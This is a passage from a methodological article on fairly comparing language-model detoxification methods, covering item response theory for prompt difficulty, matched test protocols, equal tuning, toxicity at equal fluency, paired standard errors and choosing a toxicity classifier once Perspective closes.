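Reweighting also assumes that prompts in the same class are equally difficult in both papers. *GLaM* (2021) and *GLM-130B* (2022) each test a new large language model on 10,000 RTP prompts, with 25 continuations per prompt. In both tests, more toxic prompts tend to have more toxic continuations. A set of "toxic" prompts that mostly score 0.55 is therefore likely to be easier than one that mostly scores 0.95.

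Narrower toxicity bands would reduce this problem. For instance, Naver Labs Europe released a dataset of French Reddit conversations in four files, grouped by the toxicity of the prompt. But prompts with the same toxicity score can still differ in difficulty. GPT-2's original EMT on the challenging subset was at least 0.9, which is higher than any weighted average of its scores for toxic prompts (0.75) and non-toxic prompts (0.51).

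### Estimating the difficulty of each prompt

Item response theory (IRT), which comes from educational testing, estimates a difficulty for each question as well as an ability for each test taker. Applied to detoxification, the questions would be prompts, the test takers would be treated or untreated models, and a pass would be a non-toxic continuation. In the simplest version, the Rasch model, the probability of a pass is

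P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

where θ is the model's ability and b is the prompt's difficulty.

In an invented example, model A has an ability of 2 and produces toxic text 12% of the time when a paper tests it on prompts of difficulty 0. Model B has an ability of only 1, but it produces toxic text 1.8% of the time when another paper tests it on prompts of difficulty −3. B looks better on the raw scores, but a reader who knew the difficulties could calculate both abilities from the scores and see that A is better.

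Estimating the prompts' difficulties requires a table of results with a row for each model and a column for each prompt. The table can have gaps, but the papers must share some prompts or models, or their scales can't be linked. Two independent random draws of 10,000 from RTP's 77,272 non-toxic prompts would share about 1,300 prompts, which would be enough to link them. A paper's average scores don't show which prompts it used or how each model scored on them.

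Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, tested the approach on 22 datasets and 172 language models. They estimated a model's ability from 50 questions and used it to predict the model's answers to 50 others. The predictions had an average AUC of 0.78, where AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. Predictions from the model's average score had an AUC of 0.50, no better than guessing, but this is a weak baseline because an average score gives every question the same prediction.

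In another experiment, more relevant to comparisons across papers, they scored the same model on easy and hard sets of 100 questions. On the three datasets they plotted, the IRT estimates covered the ability measured on the full dataset. The average scores formed separate clusters for easy and hard sets, and neither cluster covered it.

No published study appears to have applied IRT to toxic continuations. Truong and colleagues describe RTP in their appendix but don't include it among the 22 datasets they analysed. Those datasets do include CivilComments, but it tests whether a model recognises toxic comments, not whether it writes them. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) analyses six safety benchmarks, and *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analyses eight. These benchmarks test behaviours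 such as refusing harmful requests and answering truthfully, and none measures the toxicity of continuations.

The main obstacle is having too few models. Truong and colleagues dropped any question that fewer than 30 models had answered. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had up to 192 models, but their estimates were still unstable at first. They split the models in half and used one half to find the 25 questions that best separated safer models from less safe ones. On the benchmark AdvBench, those questions kept only 28% of their estimated separating power in the other half. Adding statistical assumptions that rule out extreme values raised this to 68%.

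Liu and colleagues tested only eight systems, all built from versions of GPT-2, on the full 10,000 prompts. HELM is a better starting point because it has saved continuations from 37 models for the same 1,000 RTP prompts. Those 37 models would pass the threshold of 30, although the estimates might still be unstable.

One advantage of RTP tests is that they usually include 25 continuations per prompt. *Beyond the Singular* (2025) shows that repeated answers from one model can be used to estimate how difficult each question is for that model. But GPT-2 Small produced no toxic continuation for 52% of non-toxic prompts, so even 25 attempts can't show which of those prompts are harder.

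A single ability score may also be too simple. In the Rasch model, the odds ratio between two models is the same on every prompt. This could be roughly true of DAPT, because under the equal-risk assumption its odds ratio per continuation is 0.41 on toxic prompts and 0.40 on non-toxic ones. A constant odds ratio is less plausible for a word filter, which can block a swear word but not a threat made in ordinary words. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that one ability explained 47% of the variation between models across their eight benchmarks, while three explained 77%.

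IRT also assumes that more ability always improves the result. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) argues that this is wrong for propensities, where too much can be as harmful as too little. Similarly, a high ability score on toxicity would not show whether a detoxification method had damaged the text. Changing the sampling settings can also change a model's answers, so an ability estimated at one temperature may not hold at another.

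### What each correction requires

From a table alone, a reader can correct only for the mix of prompts, and only if the table gives separate scores for each class. For most other differences, the reader can at best calculate a range of possible values, such as the range for PPLM's TP at k = 25.

Saved continuations make many more corrections possible. If two papers used some of the same prompts, a reader can score both papers' continuations of those prompts with one classifier and compare the methods. With 1,300 shared prompts, the difference in TP would have a standard error of at most about 0.02. This comparison is simpler than IRT and doesn't require estimates of prompt difficulty.

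TP can also be recalculated for a lower k. Suppose one of a prompt's 25 continuations is toxic. The prompt counts as 1 towards TP at k = 25, but a random selection of ten continuations would include the toxic one only 40% of the time, so the prompt counts as 0.4 at k = 10. Averaging these values over all prompts gives the expected TP for a test with ten continuations. Anyone with DAPT's continuations from 2020 could use this method to compare DAPT with PPLM at the same k, although the base models and sampling rules would still differ.

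Researchers can similarly cut long continuations to match a shorter limit if the model generated them by randomly sampling one token at a time. This doesn't work for methods that revise or select whole texts. Saved text can also reveal problems that a toxicity score doesn't reflect. Shao and colleagues found that their method shortened continuations on average and left some empty. An empty continuation can't be toxic, so it improves the score despite being useless.

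| Difference between papers | Minimum needed to correct it |
|---|---|
| Share of toxic prompts | separate scores for each class |
| Metric | classifier scores for every continuation |
| Classifier version | saved continuations and one classifier for all of them |
| Different prompts within a class | saved continuations for prompts that both papers used |
| Number or length of continuations | saved continuations if reducing, a new run if increasing |
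| Base model, decoding rule or training text | a new run |

The differences in the last row can be among the largest, and better statistics can't remove them. The text that DAPT produced on GPT-2 Small doesn't show what it would have produced on GPT-2 Large.

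## What would a matched comparison require?

Researchers who want a fair ranking have to run the methods under the same conditions from the start. A matched protocol has seven requirements:

| Requirement | Reason |
|---|---|
| The same base model, named by its exact checkpoint (the saved file of parameters) | Methods work better on some models than on others, and one name can cover both a pretrained model and a chat assistant |
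| The same prompts, published by identifier | Prompts differ in difficulty, and other researchers need the identifiers to repeat the test |
| The same k, length limit and decoding settings | Each of these can change EMT and TP even if the method stays the same |
| One classifier version, which scores all outputs on one date | A retrained classifier can create or remove a lead |
| The untreated model as a row | Readers need it to see how much toxicity a method removed and what that cost in fluency |
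| Equal tuning effort | A method can lose because nobody looked for good settings |
| Fluency and general ability, measured the same way for every row | A method can lower toxicity by damaging the model |

Training text can differ between rows of the table, because the choice of text is often part of what a paper proposes. But no method should train on the test prompts, and even a familiar method such as DAPT should be listed with a description of its training text.

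### Decoding, tuning and side effects

Even if every method gets the same decoding settings, authors still have to choose those settings. Saglam and Kalogerias argue that low temperatures are standard for chat models, and in their test DExperts and SASA barely worked at low temperatures. Their own method, TIDE, also needs little compute at low temperatures, whereas at a temperature of 1.0 it has to average several continuations at each step. Authors should test at the temperature people will use, or at both a low and an ordinary temperature if the method is for general use.

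Reducing noise is a poor reason to choose a low temperature. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the example of a model whose chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. At a temperature of zero, the model always gives its likelier answer, so its chance of being correct on each question becomes either 0 or 1. This triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4.

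Equal tuning effort means each method gets the same number of trial settings, the same tuning prompts and the same rule for picking the best setting. In *UniDetox*, Lu, Isonuma and colleagues (2025) gave rival methods more tuning than their own. They tuned three rivals separately on each of four base models, but tuned UniDetox only on GPT-2 XL. They split their ToxiGen prompts into 896 for tuning and 940 for testing. For each rival, they looked for the setting with the lowest TP among those with perplexity at most 10% above UniDetox's highest.

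Separate tuning matters because a strength setting doesn't carry over between models. Untreated GPT-2 XL and OPT-6.7B both have a perplexity of about 17.3 in this test. At the same DExperts strength, perplexity rises to 69.27 on GPT-2 XL but only 25.92 on OPT-6.7B.

The published scores don't fully follow the tuning rule. UniDetox's highest perplexity on OPT-6.7B is 16.57, which puts the limit at about 18.2, but DExperts has a perplexity of 28.19. The team may have applied the limit to the tuning prompts, where perplexities could differ. Authors who set such a limit should also check it on the test prompts.

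Perplexity depends on the model that computes it. Saglam and Kalogerias scored untreated models with larger models from the same family, which gave 3.54 for Llama 3.1 8B and 4.28 for Qwen3-4B. When Qwen3-14B scored both, the order reversed, with 4.46 for Llama and 4.09 for Qwen. One fixed scoring model is enough to compare methods on the same base model, but perplexities from different model families aren't comparable.

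A low perplexity can also hide damage, because repetitive text is easy to predict. On Llama 2 7B, the stronger version of UniDetox has the lowest TP in its table and a perplexity of 7.70, better than the untreated model's 8.56. But the share of distinct word pairs falls from 0.42 to 0.24, and accuracy on MMLU falls from 41.7% to 36.3%. Guessing would give 25%, so the model loses about a third of its advantage over chance. DExperts loses only two percentage points on MMLU. A table with only toxicity and perplexity would have shown UniDetox improving on both measures and omitted the losses in diversity and accuracy.

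### Toxicity at equal fluency

Most methods have a strength setting that trades fluency for lower toxicity, so a single table row shows only one of many possible results. Schick and colleagues published results for three strengths of self-debiasing on GPT-2 XL. They measured the model's own perplexity on Wikipedia text.

| Method | Toxic continuations | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.1% | 17.5 |
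| Self-debiasing, λ = 10 | 45.7% | 17.6 |
| Self-debiasing, λ = 50 | 34.7% | 19.2 |
| Self-debiasing, λ = 100 | 29.5% | 21.4 |
| DAPT | 51.5% | 18.8 |

The weakest setting removes 15.4 percentage points of toxicity and adds only 0.1 to perplexity. Going from λ = 50 to λ = 100 removes 5.2 points of toxicity and adds 2.2 to perplexity.

Suppose a new method produces toxic text for 33% of prompts at a perplexity of 18.4. Linear interpolation between self-debiasing's λ = 10 and λ = 50 results gives a rate of about 40% at that perplexity, so the new method is about seven percentage points better at equal fluency. If the baseline table included only the λ = 100 row, self-debiasing would look better, at 29.5%.

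Self-debiasing beats DAPT without any such estimate, because at λ = 10 it has both lower toxicity and lower perplexity. Its lead is 5.8 points at that setting and about 14 points at DAPT's perplexity of 18.8. However, DAPT has only one row. Training it on more text, or for more passes over the same text, would give it a curve too, which might come closer to self-debiasing's.

To compare two methods at equal fluency, their curves of EMT against perplexity have to cover the same range of perplexity. In the test by Saglam and Kalogerias on GPT-2 Large at a temperature of 1.0, TIDE's EMT is 0.042 lower than that of RAD at its highest strength, but TIDE's perplexity is 13.98 and RAD's is 12.22. RAD's last increase in strength lowered EMT by 0.035 and raised perplexity by 0.92. If that rate continued, RAD would reach TIDE's EMT at a perplexity of about 13.3, which is lower than TIDE's. RAD's EMT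 may well fall more slowly at higher strengths, so only a run with a stronger RAD setting would show which method is better at equal fluency.

The useful range of steering strengths differs between base models. *Breaking Bad Tokens* (2025) uses a language model to judge the fluency of 250 outputs for each setting. With constant steering on GPT-2, almost all outputs are incoherent at strengths of 1.5 and above, while Gemma stays about as fluent as before.

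Applying a method more strongly doesn't always lower toxicity. In *CausalDetox* (2026), doubling the strength of a baseline that edits 36 attention heads of Vicuna-13B raised average toxicity from 0.204 to 0.215 and perplexity from 9.35 to 10.36. Authors should therefore try several settings and keep those that no other setting beats on both measures. They should choose these settings using the tuning prompts, because picking the best of many results on the test prompts favors settings that did well by chance.

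A difference in perplexity may be too small for readers to notice. At λ = 100, people rated 87.0% of the self-debiased continuations as fluent, compared with 83.3% for plain GPT-2 XL, even though self-debiasing had raised perplexity by 3.9. A small human evaluation of the final candidates can show whether a gap in perplexity matters.

Occasionally two rows match without adjustment. When Li and colleagues tested DeStein and a less resource-intensive form of DAPT on Llama 2 13B, both had a perplexity of about 20.3 and an MMLU accuracy of 53.0%, but DeStein had the lower EMT, at 0.353 compared with 0.473. This is better evidence for DeStein than a larger EMT gap between rows that differ in fluency.

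### Comparing methods prompt by prompt

If all methods run on the same prompts, researchers can use a paired analysis. For each prompt, they subtract method B's highest toxicity score from method A's. The average of these differences is the gap in EMT. Its standard error is the standard deviation of the differences divided by the square root of the number of prompts. A prompt that is hard for both methods raises both scores, so much of its difficulty cancels out in the subtraction.

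Miller gives a formula for the standard error of the gap:

SE(A − B) = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2ρ · SE_A · SE_B)

where SE_A and SE_B are the standard errors of the two scores and ρ is the correlation between the methods' scores across prompts. Suppose there are 1,000 prompts, and the scores have standard deviations of 0.22 (the figure for untreated GPT-2 on non-toxic prompts) and 0.19. An unpaired analysis leaves out the last term and gives a standard error of 0.0092. With a correlation of 0.5, the paired standard error is 0.0065. An unpaired test would need almost 2,000 prompts for the same precision. An EMT gap of 0.015 is 1.6 standard errors in the unpaired analysis and 2.3 in the paired one.

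The correlation of 0.5 is a reasonable assumption. Wang (2025, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*) compared many pairs of models and found that the variance of the difference between two models' scores is usually close to the variance of one model's score. If both scores have the same variance, this implies a correlation of 0.5. Wang's examples come from benchmarks for skills such as coding and mathematics, so researchers who test toxicity should report the correlation they measure.

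Pairing also helps with TP. Suppose that out of 1,000 prompts, both methods produce toxic text on 100, only A does on 90, and only B does on 60. A's TP is 0.19 and B's is 0.16. The gap of 0.03 has a standard error of 0.017 unpaired and 0.012 paired, so only the paired analysis shows a clear difference. Readers can't calculate the paired standard error from the two TPs alone, because it also depends on how often both methods fail on the same prompts.

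Repeating the test with new random seeds doesn't replace this analysis. Lu, Isonuma and colleagues report the standard deviation over five runs, which measures the variation from the model's random sampling. Because every run uses the same prompts, the standard deviation leaves out what Wang calls data noise, the variation that would come from drawing different prompts.

Standard errors are too small if researchers treat related texts as independent. If each prompt has 25 continuations, the calculation should use one value per prompt, because continuations of the same prompt are not separate observations. Prompts can also be related, as in ToxiGen, where many concern the same social group. Miller found that accounting for related questions tripled the standard error on one reading test with several questions per passage.

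A table with many rows also raises the risk of false positives, because each extra comparison is another chance of one. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models and tested all six pairs at the usual 5% level. At least one pair appeared to differ in 19% of the simulations. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, reduced this to 4%. In real results for six models, five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction and three afterwards. A detoxification table with eight rows has 28 pairs, but authors who only want to compare their own method with the other seven can decide this in advance and correct for seven comparisons.

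Running the untreated model twice is a useful check that takes little compute. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a null test of this kind, in which both samples come from the same model, so any apparent effect must be false. In a detoxification test, a clear gap between the two untreated runs would point to an error, such as different decoding settings or a change of classifier.

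### Several base models and prompt types

A matched test on one base model and one set of prompts supports a ranking only for that combination. Lu, Isonuma and colleagues tested DExperts and Task Arithmetic, which subtracts the parameter changes caused by training on toxic text. On prompts about disability, Task Arithmetic has the lower toxicity probability on OPT-6.7B (0.56 against 0.65), but DExperts has the lower one on Llama 2 7B (0.35 against 0.47).

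A broader test could use three base models from different families and three prompt types, such as toxic web text, non-toxic web text and story openings. Authors would then report the paired difference for each of the nine combinations and how many of them the ranking holds in. Reporting that method A led method B in seven combinations, with no clear difference in the other two, is more useful than reporting an average over all nine, which could hide a reversal. Authors should choose the combinations before they see any results.

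Such a test requires a lot of computation. Testing five methods at four strengths on nine combinations, with 1,000 prompts per combination and 25 continuations per prompt, would produce 4.5 million continuations. At the speed Liu and colleagues measured for GeDi on GPT-2 Large, this would take about two weeks on one graphics processor, and larger models would usually take longer. Researchers can avoid most of this computation by testing every strength on just one combination and running each method on the others at a single setting, tuned to the same percentage rise in perplexity.

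### Choosing a classifier from 2027

Perspective closes at the end of 2026, so new tests need another classifier. Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, or calibrated open-weight classifiers reported alongside them. Anyone can download an open-weight classifier, so a research group can keep the exact version and reuse it years later.

No current alternative to Perspective meets both basic technical requirements, a fixed version that researchers can cite and a clear statement of what the tool measures. Detoxify is open, but its developers trained it on data from Jigsaw's competitions, so it inherits Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. It covers seven languages, compared with Perspective's 18, and according to its documentation, it scores profanity as toxic whatever the author's tone or intent. OpenAI's moderation service is free, but OpenAI can change the model behind its "latest"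 label, which would repeat the main problem with Perspective.

Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are open-weight models that receive a written definition of harmful content along with each text. This lets researchers state what they mean by toxicity, but two teams with different definitions are in effect using different classifiers. Authors therefore need to publish the full wording of the definition as well as the model version.

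Hartmann and colleagues also want the classifier to be independent of the systems it evaluates. In a detoxification table, no method should have used the scoring classifier for training, for selecting text or during generation. If one did, rescoring the outputs with a second classifier can show whether that method's lead depends on the classifier it used.

Human labels can correct the classifier's error rate if researchers collect them separately for each method. Suppose a classifier flags 4% of method A's continuations and 2% of method B's. Raters agree with 60% of the flags for A and 30% for B, and find that 0.5% of the unflagged texts are toxic for both. The corrected rates are:

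A: 0.04 × 0.60 + 0.96 × 0.005 = 2.9%

B: 0.02 × 0.30 + 0.98 × 0.005 = 1.1%

After correction, B's rate is 62% lower than A's, compared with 50% lower using the classifier alone. Applying A's 60% to both methods would have overstated B's toxicity. Raters also need to see unflagged texts to find the abuse that the classifier misses. Most of the output is unflagged, so the sample has to be large. Authors should also report how often raters agree. In the study by Schick and colleagues, agreement on toxicity was 78%.

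### The minimum for a small budget

Authors who can't run the full protocol can still make a sound comparison by running every method on the same small random subset of prompts. At the speed above, GeDi would take about two hours to generate 25 continuations for each of 1,000 prompts. A method as slow as PPLM could run on 200 of those prompts, as long as its comparison with the other methods uses only those 200. Under the same assumptions as before, the paired standard error of an EMT gap would be about 0.015, which is small enough to detect a difference of 0.05.

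If authors copy a row from an earlier paper, they should give its source and all its settings, and keep it out of the ranking. Pozzobon and colleagues advise researchers to rescore earlier continuations whenever these are public, and to assume the old scores are out of date when the continuations aren't available. Rescoring doesn't require generating new text, so it takes much less work than rerunning a method.

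Authors should also release their own continuations, with the scores, the code and the scoring date. For benchmarks that keep adding models, Pozzobon and colleagues suggest rescoring a fixed set of control texts with each addition. If those scores change, the organisers should rescore the continuations from every earlier model. A small research group could do the same with a few hundred saved texts.

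A note under a table could record all this in one paragraph. In the following example, the new results are invented, and the PPLM row comes from the 2021 DExperts paper:

> Every row uses the original OpenAI checkpoint of GPT-2 Large (774M). The new rows use 1,000 random RTP prompts that are non-toxic by the 2020 labels, with 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens per prompt, nucleus sampling at 0.9 and temperature 1.0. Detoxify scored all new outputs on 12 January 2027. Each method was tuned on 200 separate prompts by trying 12 settings and keeping the one with the lowest EMT among those with output perplexity of at most 30 by GPT-2 XL. Method A's EMT was 0.021 lower than method B's (95% interval 0.008 to 0.034), paired by prompt with a correlation of 0.5. Both methods' MMLU accuracy was within one point of the untreated model's. The PPLM row comes from Liu and colleagues (2021) and is not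 ranked. It uses the same sampling settings and a step size of 0.20, but a different set of 1,000 non-toxic prompts, and it was scored with Perspective in 2021 or earlier. The repository contains the prompt identifiers, the saved Detoxify model file, and the continuations and scores for all new rows.
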